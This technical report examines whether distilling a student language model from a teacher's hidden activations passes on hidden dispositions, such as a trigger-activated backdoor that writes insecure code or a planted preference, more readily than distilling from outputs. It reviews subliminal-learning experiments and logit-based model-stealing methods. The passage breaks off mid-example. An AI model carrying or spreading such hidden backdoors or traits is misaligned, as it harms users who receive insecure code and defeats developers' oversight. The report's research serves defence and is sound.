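# Do activation-level distillation targets carry hidden dispositions that output distillation would not?

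## What a teacher model can pass to its student

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to get a small model that performs nearly as well as a large one, and sometimes to merge several specialist models into one. The student can copy the text that the teacher writes, the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, or the activations, which are the numbers that the teacher computes internally on the way to those probabilities. Activations give the student far more to copy, and some of it may be information that nobody intended to pass on.

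A developer might download a language model from a public repository to distil it into a smaller one, unaware that an attacker has given it a backdoor. Whenever a certain odd string, the trigger, appears in the prompt, the model writes code with a security hole in it. It behaves well on all other prompts. The developer's training prompts don't contain the trigger, so the teacher writes ordinary text for them, and its output probabilities look ordinary too. Its activations might not, because the mechanism that recognizes the trigger is somewhere among them, even when idle. Would a student that copies the activations acquire the backdoor, when a student that copies only text or probabilities would not?

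The setting is realistic because developers increasingly take their teachers from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Taught Well Learned Ill*. They also describe the usual expectation that most backdoors are unlikely to survive distillation on clean data, because the student learns only the teacher's normal behaviour. Their own attack is one of several exceptions. A backdoor is convenient to study because the experimenter knows the trigger. It is one kind of hidden disposition, meaning any tendency of the teacher that does not show in its behaviour on the distillation data. A preference or a broad leaning towards harmful conduct can also be a hidden disposition.

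Researchers have directly compared copying activations with copying outputs in backdoored image classifiers. No matched comparison seems to exist yet for language models with a known hidden disposition, so a good deal of what we can say about them is inference from related experiments.

### What the student copies

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

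$$h^{(k+1)} = h^{(k)} + f^{(k+1)}\big(h^{(k)}\big)$$

The vector at a given layer and token position is a hidden state. Every layer reads from and adds to a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the output head (or, in language models, the unembedding matrix) turns the final hidden state into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

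In *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training*, Guigon, Dixon and Sander (2026) trained a teacher with 34 layers, hidden states of 2,560 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each position in a text, that teacher can give its student one token, 32,000 probabilities, or about 87,000 activations if a developer keeps every layer.

**Sequence distillation** uses the token. The teacher writes a response $y_1, \dots, y_n$ to a prompt $x$, and the student minimizes the cross-entropy on it, which means raising the probability $p_S$ that it gives to each token the teacher wrote:

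$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seq}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Training a student on a teacher's text requires no other access to the teacher, so it works with closed commercial models. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), the small open model Llama-3.2-3B improved its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 0.76% to between 51% and 55% after training on solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

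**Logit distillation** uses the whole distribution. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{T,t}^{\tau} \,\|\, p_{S,t}^{\tau}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $T$ and $S$ mark the teacher and student. The temperature $\tau$ divides the logits before the softmax. A value above 1 flattens both distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more. It also shrinks the gradients, and the factor $\tau^2$ corrects for this.

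Sequence and logit distillation are closely related. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) shows that minimizing this KL divergence at a temperature of 1 is equivalent to minimizing cross-entropy against the teacher's full distribution. Sampled text replaces that distribution with a single draw from it. With enough samples, both losses train the student towards the same distribution, though sampled text gives a noisier signal. It makes sense to group the two as output distillation, since both copy only the output of the teacher's last layer.

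With vocabularies of 128,000 tokens and more, developers usually keep only the $k$ most likely tokens rather than the teacher's whole distribution. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) lists published values of $k$ from 10 to 128. The technical report of the language model *Motif 3* (2026) describes distilling seven specialist teachers into one student with even less information, using only the log probability that the teacher gave to each token the student had sampled.

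**Activation-level distillation**, which many papers call feature or hidden-state distillation, compares hidden states at a chosen set of layers $\Lambda$. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRD*, use the plain squared error, here written for $n$ token positions and hidden states of width $d$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|\,n}\sum_{l \in \Lambda}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert h_{S,t}^{(l)} - h_{T,t}^{(l)} \big\rVert^2$$

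The student's activations $h_S$ can be compared directly with the teacher's activations $h_T$ only if the two models have the same width. If the widths differ, the developer trains a projection $W$ along with the student, compares $W h_S$ with $h_T$, and discards $W$ after training.

Many methods also compare only the directions of the vectors, with the loss $1 - \cos(W h_S, h_T)$. Guigon and colleagues normalize both vectors before taking the squared error, because the residual stream can grow a great deal with depth and a student with fewer layers cannot match the teacher's scale. This is equivalent to the cosine loss, since the squared distance between two unit vectors is $2(1 - \cos)$.

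**Relation-based distillation** matches the similarities between the teacher's representations and leaves the representations themselves alone. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *MTA*, average the hidden states over each word or phrase $i$ to get a vector $u_i$, and then ask that the distances between these vectors agree:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rel}} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\big(\delta(u_i^S, u_j^S) - \delta(u_i^T, u_j^T)\big)^2$$

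The function $\delta$ is the cosine distance, and the weights $w_{ij}$ favour the more important words. Rotating the student's whole activation space would not change this loss. A relation-based target therefore does not determine what each direction in the student represents, which matters if the concern is about one particular direction.

This report classifies distillation methods by the quantity in the loss, regardless of what the developer stores. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese model, describes a pipeline that counts as output distillation even though it saves the teachers' last hidden states. The pipeline feeds those states through the teacher's output head to rebuild the logits, and the loss is a KL divergence on the logits. It saves hidden states because they take up less storage than logits. For the open model Qwen3-8B, Khanbayov and Kurban put a final hidden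 state at 8,192 bytes per position and the full set of logits at 303,872.

All these losses compare teacher and student only on the distillation data, which in the backdoor case includes no prompts containing the trigger. Matching hidden states on clean prompts teaches the student to copy the trigger detector's inactive state, but this falls short of teaching it to detect triggers. Activation targets therefore may not transmit backdoors, however much information they contain. They might transmit a preference, though, if it shifts the hidden states a little on every prompt, including the clean ones.

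### Who uses activation targets

Training a student on its teacher's activations is about as old as modern distillation. Romero and colleagues introduced FitNets for image networks in 2015. It first trained the lower part of the student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate activations through a learned projection, then ran ordinary distillation on the whole network. In 2020, two well-known methods applied related targets to BERT-style language models, which read text but do not generate it. In Guigon and colleagues' account of this history, TinyBERT matches attention maps (the weights with which each token draws on the others), while MiniLM matches relations among the vectors that attention passes along, which puts it closer to the relation-based family.

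For models that generate text, outputs are still the normal target. DeepSeek and the developers of Motif 3 both match outputs, as do Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, who work at NVIDIA and call final logits effective and simpler to implement. Large developers often keep their distillation recipes secret, so nobody outside can be certain. In the open literature, activation targets are a lively research topic, with several new methods in 2026:

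- OPRD, the method of Yang and colleagues, matches hidden states at all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It is "on-policy", meaning that the student writes the training text and the teacher processes that same text.
- MTA adds two terms to an existing output loss: the relation-based loss above, and a cosine loss on hidden states through a learned projection.
- Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DISTILLLENS*, multiply intermediate hidden states by the output head, as if each layer were the last, and match the resulting token distributions. The student copies the teacher's half-finished predictions, layer by layer.

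Studies disagree on whether activation-level targets beat a good output target. Guigon and colleagues trained students of 123 and 735 million parameters from random starting weights, with equal compute for every method, and found no consistent advantage. The larger student's best loss on held-out text was 2.609 with logits alone and 2.607 or 2.608 with a hidden-layer target added. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a gain of 2–3% over logits alone for students built by copying some of the teacher's layers. Yang and colleagues, whose teacher is a further-trained version of the student, report 49.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 47.1% for their best output baseline.

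Activation targets may help when the student is already closely related to the teacher, which would reconcile these results. This is a guess from three experiments that differ in many other ways, and Guigon and colleagues suspect that earlier studies compared hidden-layer methods with poorly tuned output baselines. If the guess is right, developers have the most reason to copy activations when teacher and student share an initialization, which is also the condition under which language models have picked up traits from unrelated data.

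### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose someone distils the backdoored teacher twice, once through output probabilities and once through hidden states, and only the second student has the backdoor. The hidden states could be the cause, but so could some other difference between the two runs.

Both runs need the same teacher and the same data, including the response tokens. This is difficult with on-policy training, because each student writes its own training text and the texts diverge as the students do. The students also need the same starting weights, and the experimenter has to state how those weights relate to the teacher's. Yang and colleagues note that two models with identical architecture but different initializations have misaligned activations, so a direct squared error between them is meaningless. In their experiment, the student's last-layer hidden states had a cosine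 similarity of about 95% with the teacher's before training began. A backdoor that passes between models this similar may not pass between less similar ones.

The student's architecture also has to match across runs. A student narrower than its teacher cannot reproduce every direction in the teacher's activations, and a squared-error loss will tend to drop the directions that vary least on the training data. If the training prompts don't contain the trigger, the direction that detects it is plausibly one of these, so a null result with a narrow student would be weak evidence about a student as wide as its teacher.

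The two students should also be about equally good at the ordinary task. The standard measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour, and a student that has learned almost nothing can score low simply because it does nothing reliably. Making the students comparable takes equal effort in training both. Guigon and colleagues match compute and search over settings such as the learning rate for the output baseline too, which they say the literature rarely does with the same care.

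The last requirement is a control for triggers that work without a backdoor. In image experiments the attacker often optimizes the trigger pattern, as Chen and colleagues do before they train their teacher, and an optimized pattern can fool even a clean classifier. The experimenter should therefore distil a third student from a clean teacher, show it the same trigger, and count only the attack success above that student's rate.

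OPRD's experiment had a different purpose, but its design is close to the one needed here. Its runs all use the same teacher, starting student, prompts and training schedule. However, the experiment compares complete hidden states with partial outputs, because its two output baselines use only 1 and 16 tokens per position. Some of the gap between the methods could therefore come from the truncation. The experiment also measures mathematical accuracy, and its teacher has no known hidden disposition to pass on.

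### Feature and behaviour

The backdoor can carry over to the student in two senses. The student can contain the teacher's internal feature, for instance a direction in its activations that responds to the trigger, or it can show the behaviour of writing the insecure code.

The attack success rate measures the behaviour. To test for the feature, a researcher can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish triggered prompts from clean ones using the student's hidden states. A successful probe is weak evidence by itself, because an odd string in the prompt will change the hidden states of almost any language model. The researcher again needs to compare the result with that for the clean teacher's student.

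A student can match its teacher's outputs without matching its internal activations. Dhakal and colleagues show that a small GPT-2 student trained on outputs agrees with its teacher at the final layer but diverges notably in earlier layers. Song and Zheng describe a method, LastOPD, that they applied to teachers and students of different sizes. The student's hidden states kept getting closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on the task eventually collapsed. High similarity between hidden states is therefore poor evidence of how a student will behave.

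In the developer's case, the student could contain a working trigger detector that no later layer uses. This is easiest to imagine when the developer matches only a middle layer and trains the rest of the network on clean outputs. The student could also acquire the behaviour through a different internal mechanism, which a search for the teacher's feature would miss. A detector without the behaviour is a smaller concern because only the behaviour harms the people who use the student, though later fine-tuning might conceivably connect the detector to the output.

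## A digit classifier that learns from noise

Even a very small student network can learn more than the behaviour its teacher shows, contrary to the usual expectation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) trained a student that could read handwritten digits although it had never seen a digit, a digit label or any of the teacher's scores for digits. They call the general effect subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data unrelated in meaning to that trait. Most of their experiments use language models, but the digit version is easier to analyse because the outputs that the student copies are separate from the outputs that reveal the trait.

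### The experiment

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Their network takes the 784 pixels of an image, passes them through two hidden layers of 256 units each, and produces 13 logits. Ten of these are scores for the digits 0 to 9. The other three, the auxiliary logits, don't stand for anything. The procedure has four steps:

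1. The teacher and the student start from the same random weights.
2. The teacher trains on 50,000 labelled digits for five epochs (passes through the data). Its loss uses only the ten digit logits.
3. The student trains for five epochs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its loss is the KL divergence between the teacher's auxiliary logits and its own, after a softmax over the three.
4. The student classifies 10,000 real digits with its ten digit logits, which played no part in its training.

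The students averaged 55.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Cloud and colleagues' original result was over 50%, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, got 54.3% with hidden layers of 512 units and a teacher that scored 94.3%.

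The student can learn this way because all 13 logits are weighted sums of the same last hidden layer's activations. The output head has one row of weights for each logit. Digit training doesn't change the teacher's three auxiliary rows, but it changes the hidden layers underneath, so the auxiliary logits change too, even when the input is noise. To reproduce them, the student has to change its own hidden layers, which are also used to compute its digit logits.

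Cloud and colleagues compare the result with an older one from Hinton and colleagues, whose student learned to recognize 3s after training on the teacher's full set of logits for images of the other digits. Unlike the student trained on noise, Hinton's student had seen handwriting and digit logits.

In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels, for example with every digit shifted to another one in a cycle, and the students picked up the scrambled labelling. This rules out the possibility that training on noise simply improves the hidden layers in some general way, because the students copied what their particular teacher had learned.

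### The one-step theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about why this happens. Suppose that the teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and that training moves the teacher a small distance to $\theta_0 + \Delta_T$. The student then takes one small gradient step $\Delta_S$ towards matching any of the teacher's outputs, on any input. The theorem guarantees that

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T \rangle \ge 0$$

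The student's step either points partly towards the teacher's new weights or is at right angles to that direction.

The proof is short if the student minimizes a squared error, the case that Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, work through. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the outputs that the student copies, and let $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, taken at $\theta_0$. Because the teacher has moved only a little, its outputs have changed by about $J\Delta_T$. The student's gradient step, with learning rate $\eta$, is then

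$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top\big(a(x;\theta_0+\Delta_T) - a(x;\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$$

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta_T \rangle \approx \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This is zero only if the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the copied outputs. The argument assumes nothing about what $x$ depicts, so $x$ can be noise. It also holds if $a$ stands for hidden activations, which matters later for comparing the two kinds of target.

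Moving towards the teacher's weights also improves digit reading, at least in the simplest case. If the teacher took a single gradient step on the digit loss, then $\Delta_T = -\eta_T \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{digit}}(\theta_0)$, where $\eta_T$ is its learning rate. To first order, the student's step changes its own digit loss by

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{digit}}(\theta_0), \Delta_S \rangle = -\tfrac{1}{\eta_T}\langle \Delta_T, \Delta_S \rangle \le 0$$

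so the loss falls or stays level. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, reach the same conclusion by following the change through to the digit logits.

This guarantee is rather weak. It holds only near $\theta_0$, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it covers the student's first step but not the rest of training. It also doesn't give the size of the effect, which Madl proposes to estimate before training with a test called coverage. Finally, the proof requires the student and teacher to start from the same parameters, because otherwise their outputs differ for reasons unrelated to what the teacher learned.

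Chauhan and Shah tested how far the teacher's weights can move from their starting point before the effect disappears, by raising the teacher's learning rate. Students scored 49.9% at a rate of 0.001 and 27.5% at 0.003, then fell to chance (10.4%) at 0.01, although the teacher trained at 0.01 still read 94.8% of digits correctly. That teacher's auxiliary logits held about as much information about the digit as before, roughly 1.8 bits. Students also did somewhat worse at very low learning rates, scoring 43.2% at 0.00001. This fits the account in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, where a larger move first makes the teacher's signal clearer and then makes less of it recoverable.

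### Many small steps

A student in Kitkana and Arora's experiment takes roughly 300 steps, and the theorem covers only one of them. To see what happens on the others, they compared the gradient of the loss that the student was minimizing on noise with the gradient of the digit loss throughout training. They computed the digit gradient at the student's current weights, using 10,000 labelled digits that neither model had trained on. A positive inner product between the two gradients means that a step on the noise loss also improves digit reading.

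The inner product of the two gradients was positive on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. Even so, this is larger than chance would typically produce. The network has about 270,000 weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.002, which is negative as often as positive. A small bias can add up if it persists for hundreds of steps.

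Kitkana and Arora then tested whether the bias causes the learning. Whenever the student's gradient had a positive inner product with the digit gradient, they subtracted its component along the digit gradient. The students still matched the auxiliary logits as well as before, but their digit accuracy fell to 10.1%. This is strong evidence that the alignment matters. However, the intervention removed the steps' benefit to digit reading and left any harm in place, which may be why the digit loss rose well above that of the untouched students. Removing the component on every step, whatever its sign, would be a cleaner test.

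Li and colleagues suggest how such a weak signal survives. They split each change in the student's digit logits into three parts. The first always pushes towards the correct digit, for the same reason as in the theorem. The second comes from the network's derivatives changing gradually as it trains, and the third from the teacher's training on other images. They treat the other two as noise and assume that it averages out over many steps, while the first part accumulates. Their measurements are consistent with this assumption. The push towards the correct digit was noisy but persistently positive for students that shared the teacher's starting weights, and near zero for students that didn't.

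Temporarily weakening the alignment does little good. Kitkana and Arora tested liminal training, a proposed defence that keeps the student's outputs close to those of the untrained network during the first epoch and then gradually relaxes this constraint. The students still reached 49.0%.

### What the two models have to share

Cloud and colleagues' theorem assumes that the teacher and student start with the same weights, and experiments seem to confirm that this is necessary. Li and colleagues' single-hidden-layer students scored 75.2% with the teacher's initialization and 9.5% without it. Madl's students were also at chance when the teacher came from a different seed.

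However, a new seed changes the hidden layers, the auxiliary rows of the output head and the digit rows all at once. Brockers and colleagues changed them separately, with 20 seeds per condition, in a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. When they gave the student new random hidden layers but kept both parts of the output head, it did worse than a student that shared all of the teacher's starting weights, but it still learned to read digits if it had enough auxiliary logits to copy. This also worked, though less well, for students with one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher and for a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters.

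The theorem can't explain these cases, because there is no shared $\theta_0$. Brockers and colleagues attribute them to the output head. If the student reproduces $m$ auxiliary logits using the same auxiliary rows as the teacher, its last hidden layer must match the teacher's along the $m$ directions defined by those rows. The information about each digit is spread over all $d$ dimensions of the layer, so about $m/d$ of it lies in those directions. With 256 hidden units, that is about 4% for 10 auxiliary logits and 20% for 50. The student's digit rows also match the teacher's, so they can use the transferred information to classify digits.

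This works only if what the student learns on noise also holds on real digits, which depends on the student's architecture and the kind of noise. If the student's first hidden layer was too narrow, it couldn't reproduce the teacher's outputs, and if it was too wide, it overfitted the noise. Li and colleagues found that in their simple network, independent random pixels transferred more than real digit images did, and they suggest that noise exercises more of the network. The convolutional student of Brockers and colleagues did better on smoothly varying noise, presumably because its filters respond to spatial structure.

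New digit rows left the students' accuracy at chance, however many auxiliary logits they copied. The student never trains these rows, so if they are random, every assignment of the ten digits to the ten outputs is equally likely, and the average accuracy must be one in ten. New auxiliary rows lowered accuracy substantially but not all the way to chance, because the student does train those rows and can partly realign them.

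The interventions of Li and colleagues and of Chauhan and Shah point the same way:

| Change to the student | Accuracy | Accuracy without the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights in the whole output head | 9.3% | 64.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| New random weights in the auxiliary rows only | 38.0% | 64.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| First layer frozen at its starting weights | 15.2% | 42.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
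| Output head frozen at its starting weights | 38.2% | 42.3% | Chauhan and Shah |
| Output head frozen at its starting weights | 73.1% | 75.2% | Li and colleagues |

Chauhan and Shah used only five seeds per condition, and their baseline was 42.3% in one set of runs and 64.3% in another, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful. The large differences are clear enough to show that the student needs the teacher's output head at the start but doesn't need to train it. The learning happens in the hidden layers, mostly in the first one.

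### Do the hidden layers come to match?

Chauhan and Shah attribute this result to alignment between the student's and teacher's hidden representations. They measured alignment with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure, even if one is a rotated version of the other. They moved the teacher's starting weights away from the student's in 16 stages and computed the CKA between the two models' second hidden layers on real digits. CKA and the student's accuracy fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. Accuracy had fallen about halfway when CKA reached 0.85, and it was at chance when CKA was below about 0.70.

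The correlation is strong, but the experiment changed both the output head and the hidden layers, so it can't show which mattered. High CKA also doesn't guarantee high accuracy. When Chauhan and Shah raised the teacher's learning rate, accuracy fell to chance while CKA was still 0.89, a value at which students in the other experiment did fairly well. A plausible reason is that the teacher's digit rows had moved, leaving the student with a good representation but outdated rows for classifying digits from it. CKA can't detect this because it doesn't measure the output head.

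Another of their experiments supports the idea that the student must be able to use the teacher's signal as well as receive it. They averaged the auxiliary logits of several teachers with different starting weights. The average from five teachers contained as much information about the digit as the logits from one, again about 1.8 bits, but the student's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 19.8%.

Most of these findings are compatible. For the student to read digits, its last hidden layer must come to resemble the teacher's, as Chauhan and Shah hold, and its digit rows must fit that layer, as Brockers and colleagues show. Kitkana and Arora describe how training from a shared start leads to this. Li and colleagues' claim that shared initialization is a strict prerequisite doesn't stand, since their control changed the output head too. Brockers and colleagues' opposite claim, that a closely matched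 initialization is unnecessary, needs some qualification. A student can learn something without one, but by their own analysis it needs both the shared start and the shared head to do well. In their experiments, the heads are compatible only because both models received the same random ones. Even a fully shared start failed when the last hidden layer was extremely wide, mainly because the student's auxiliary rows drifted during training.

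### Outputs are already a channel

The student in this experiment copies only the teacher's outputs. With enough noise images, Brockers and colleagues got about 83% accuracy from a single auxiliary logit, which is one number per image. The noise is unrelated to digits, so the student learns about them from the teacher's responses, and someone inspecting the images and the numbers would have no reason to think of handwriting. A developer therefore can't rule out hidden transfer just by distilling outputs instead of activations.

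It is less clear how much of this carries over to a hidden disposition in a language model. The teacher here learned only to read digits, so that skill accounts for the whole change in its weights, whereas a backdoor or a preference would be a small part of what a language model has learned. The mechanism may also differ. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect in language models to a constant shift in the activations. In the same paper, a digit student that trained only its biases, which can only add a constant shift to each layer, stayed near 10% accuracy.

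## What an activation target adds to an output target

The digit student had only outputs to copy, and it still learned to read digits. An activation target can therefore make a difference only if it carries something that the outputs lack or carry more weakly. Whether it does depends mainly on which layer the student matches. Published work settles most of the question for the last layer. For earlier layers and for backdoors, the argument relies on small calculations made in this report, which nobody seems to have tested on a trained language model.

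### The last hidden state is already in the probabilities

The output head computes the logits as $z = Wh$, where the final hidden state $h$ has $d$ numbers and $W$ has one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary. $V$ is usually several times larger than $d$, so there are more equations than unknowns, and anyone who knows $W$ and $z$ can solve for $h$.

The student sees probabilities, which contain slightly less information than logits, because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change them. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, show how to undo the softmax up to that constant. One takes the logarithm of each probability and subtracts the average of the logarithms:

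$$\tilde z_i = \log p_i - \frac{1}{V}\sum_{j=1}^{V} \log p_j$$

This gives the logits with their mean removed. Let $\tilde W$ be the output head with the mean of each column removed, so that $\tilde z = \tilde W h$. If $\tilde W$ has full column rank, then

$$h = (\tilde W^\top \tilde W)^{-1}\,\tilde W^\top \tilde z$$

The rank condition means that moving the hidden state in any direction changes some logits relative to others. A move that raised all logits equally would not change the probabilities.

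Suppose a head has three tokens and two hidden dimensions, and its rows are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The hidden state $(1, 0.5)$ gives logits of 1, 0.5 and −1.5, and probabilities of about 0.592, 0.359 and 0.049. Their logarithms are −0.524, −1.024 and −3.024, with a mean of −1.524. Subtracting the mean recovers the logits, and the first two are the hidden state.

Real models come close to meeting the rank condition. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) sent models many random prompts, stacked the logit vectors into a matrix, and found its rank from the point where its singular values drop sharply. The rank equals $d$ if the head and the hidden states both have full rank. They got 8,192 for LLaMA 65B, which is correct, and 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, where the correct value is 2,048. The clear exception was GPT-2 Small, at 757 instead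 of 768. They also extracted the entire output heads of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. Finlayson and colleagues used a similar method to estimate that gpt-3.5-turbo has a hidden size of about 4,096.

These attackers didn't know $W$, so they could recover it only up to a linear change of basis, a limit that *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) restates. But if a student uses the teacher's output head and reproduces the teacher's full probabilities exactly, its last hidden state must equal the teacher's. If the student instead has its own full-rank head, matching the probabilities exactly gives $\tilde W_S h_S = \tilde W_T h_T$, so the two last hidden states are linear transformations of each other. An activation loss with a learned projection would accept that as a match.

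An experiment by Li and colleagues is consistent with this. They used a system prompt to tell a Qwen2.5-7B teacher to love cats, then had it write number sequences. Students trained on the sequences as text named cats as their favourite animal in 91.1% of answers, against 3.1% for the base model. Students trained instead to match the teacher's last hidden state on such sequences came close to the teacher's rate of 90.1%. Matching 500 of the 3,584 dimensions was enough for about 88%. However, the two kinds of student trained for different lengths of time and on different amounts of data, and both came so close to the teacher's rate that the experiment could hardly have shown an advantage for either.

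### Partial outputs and earlier layers

The argument above holds only if the student is given the full probabilities. A developer who keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens gives the student at most $k$ equations for $d$ unknowns. With $k = 128$ and $d = 2{,}560$, most of the last hidden state remains undetermined, so matching it directly adds information. Sampled text provides even less information about the hidden state at each position.

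Even with full probabilities, an output loss doesn't correct all errors equally. If the student's last hidden state differs from the teacher's by a small $\delta$, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W\,\delta$$

whereas a squared error on hidden states gives every direction the same weight. With only two tokens, the KL divergence weights an error in the difference between their logits by $p(1-p)$. That is 0.25 when the teacher is undecided and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. A hidden-state loss could therefore teach the student things that an output loss teaches very slowly, although both have the same optimum. Li and colleagues go too far in calling a language model's output head a "mathematically perfect, lossless" filter. Full rank ensures that every direction gets through, but some may get through much more weakly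 than others. Their argument for equal strength treats the head's weights as random, which they aren't after training.

Activation targets from earlier layers can add information that the output lacks. Later layers can discard information as they compute the last hidden state, so many different intermediate states may lead to the same output. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model discards in *What do your logits know?* They showed vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the best layer's hidden state could recover almost everything about the scene, including the colours of objects that the question didn't mention. The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", mainly revealed things that affected the answer, such as noise in the image. Larger sets of logits also revealed the size and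 material of the object in question, and some information about the background.

This shows that hidden states contain a lot of information that isn't in the most visible part of the output. But Fedzechkina and colleagues compare the best layer with a selection of logits, so some of the gap comes from leaving out the other logits and some from the depth of the layer. A probe also shows only that information is present, and a student may not learn to use it.

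### What the first training step can see

Cloud and colleagues' one-step theorem doesn't say how closely the student's first step agrees with the teacher's weight change $\Delta$. For a squared error, the step on a single input is proportional to $J^\top J\Delta$, as in the proof of the theorem. Madl averages this over the distillation data, which makes the first step proportional to

$$F\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_x\big[J^\top J\big]$$

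For a softmax loss, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ goes between $J^\top$ and $J$. Madl's proposed test, coverage, is the cosine between the first step and $\Delta$. Across 54 kinds of noise in the digit experiment, coverage predicted the students' accuracy with a rank correlation of 0.95, so it is worth calculating even though it describes only that first step.

The extension to activation targets is simple, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. If the developer adds a squared error on activations with weight $\lambda$, the student's first step becomes

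$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,(F_{\text{out}} + \lambda F_{\text{hid}})\,\Delta$$

where $F_{\text{hid}}$ uses the derivatives of the matched activations. For two squared errors, the inner product with the teacher's change is

$$\langle \Delta_S, \Delta \rangle \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_{\text{out}}\Delta\rVert^2 + \eta\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert J_{\text{hid}}\Delta\rVert^2$$

Neither the output loss nor the activation loss can be negative, so they can't cancel each other out. The combined loss fails to detect a weight change only if, on the distillation data, the change affects neither the outputs nor the matched activations.

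If the developer matches only the last hidden state and the output head stays fixed, then $J_{\text{out}} = WJ_{\text{hid}}$. When the centred head has full column rank, the hidden-state and output terms miss exactly the same weight changes. This restates the earlier result about the last layer. Some weight changes affect an earlier layer but not the outputs, so matching that layer can detect changes that the output term misses.

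The weight $\lambda$ matters too. Suppose that a model has two weights, and that training changed both of the teacher's by 1, so $\Delta = (1, 1)$. The outputs respond only to the first weight and the matched hidden units only to the second, each with a sensitivity of 1. The student's step is then proportional to $(1, \lambda)$:

| $\lambda$ | Direction of the step | Cosine with $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
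| 0 (outputs only) | (1, 0) | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.1) | 0.77 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1.00 |
| 10 | (1, 10) | 0.77 |
| 100 | (1, 100) | 0.71 |

A very large $\lambda$ gives the same cosine as no activation term, because the student neglects the first weight instead of the second. Whether this makes a hidden disposition more or less likely to transfer depends on which weight holds it. If the second weight holds the disposition and the first holds the ordinary task, outputs alone transmit none of the disposition, while a large $\lambda$ transmits it but the student learns less of the task. If the first weight holds the disposition, a large $\lambda$ makes it a smaller share of what the student learns.

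The table assumes plain gradient descent. Li and colleagues and Chauhan and Shah both train their digit students with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size. Adam's first step here would be about $(1, 1)$ for any positive $\lambda$. In a real network most weights affect both outputs and hidden units, so Adam wouldn't remove the trade-off completely. The linear approximation also gets worse as the teacher moves further from its starting point. In Madl's digit networks, the cosine between the real first step and $F\Delta$ fell from 0.98 to 0.87.

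### A backdoor that clean outputs don't show

Backdoors give activation targets their best opportunity to add something, because clean outputs may contain no sign of the backdoor at all. Suppose that a backdoored teacher computes

$$f = h_1 + 10\cdot\max(0,\; h_2 - 1)$$

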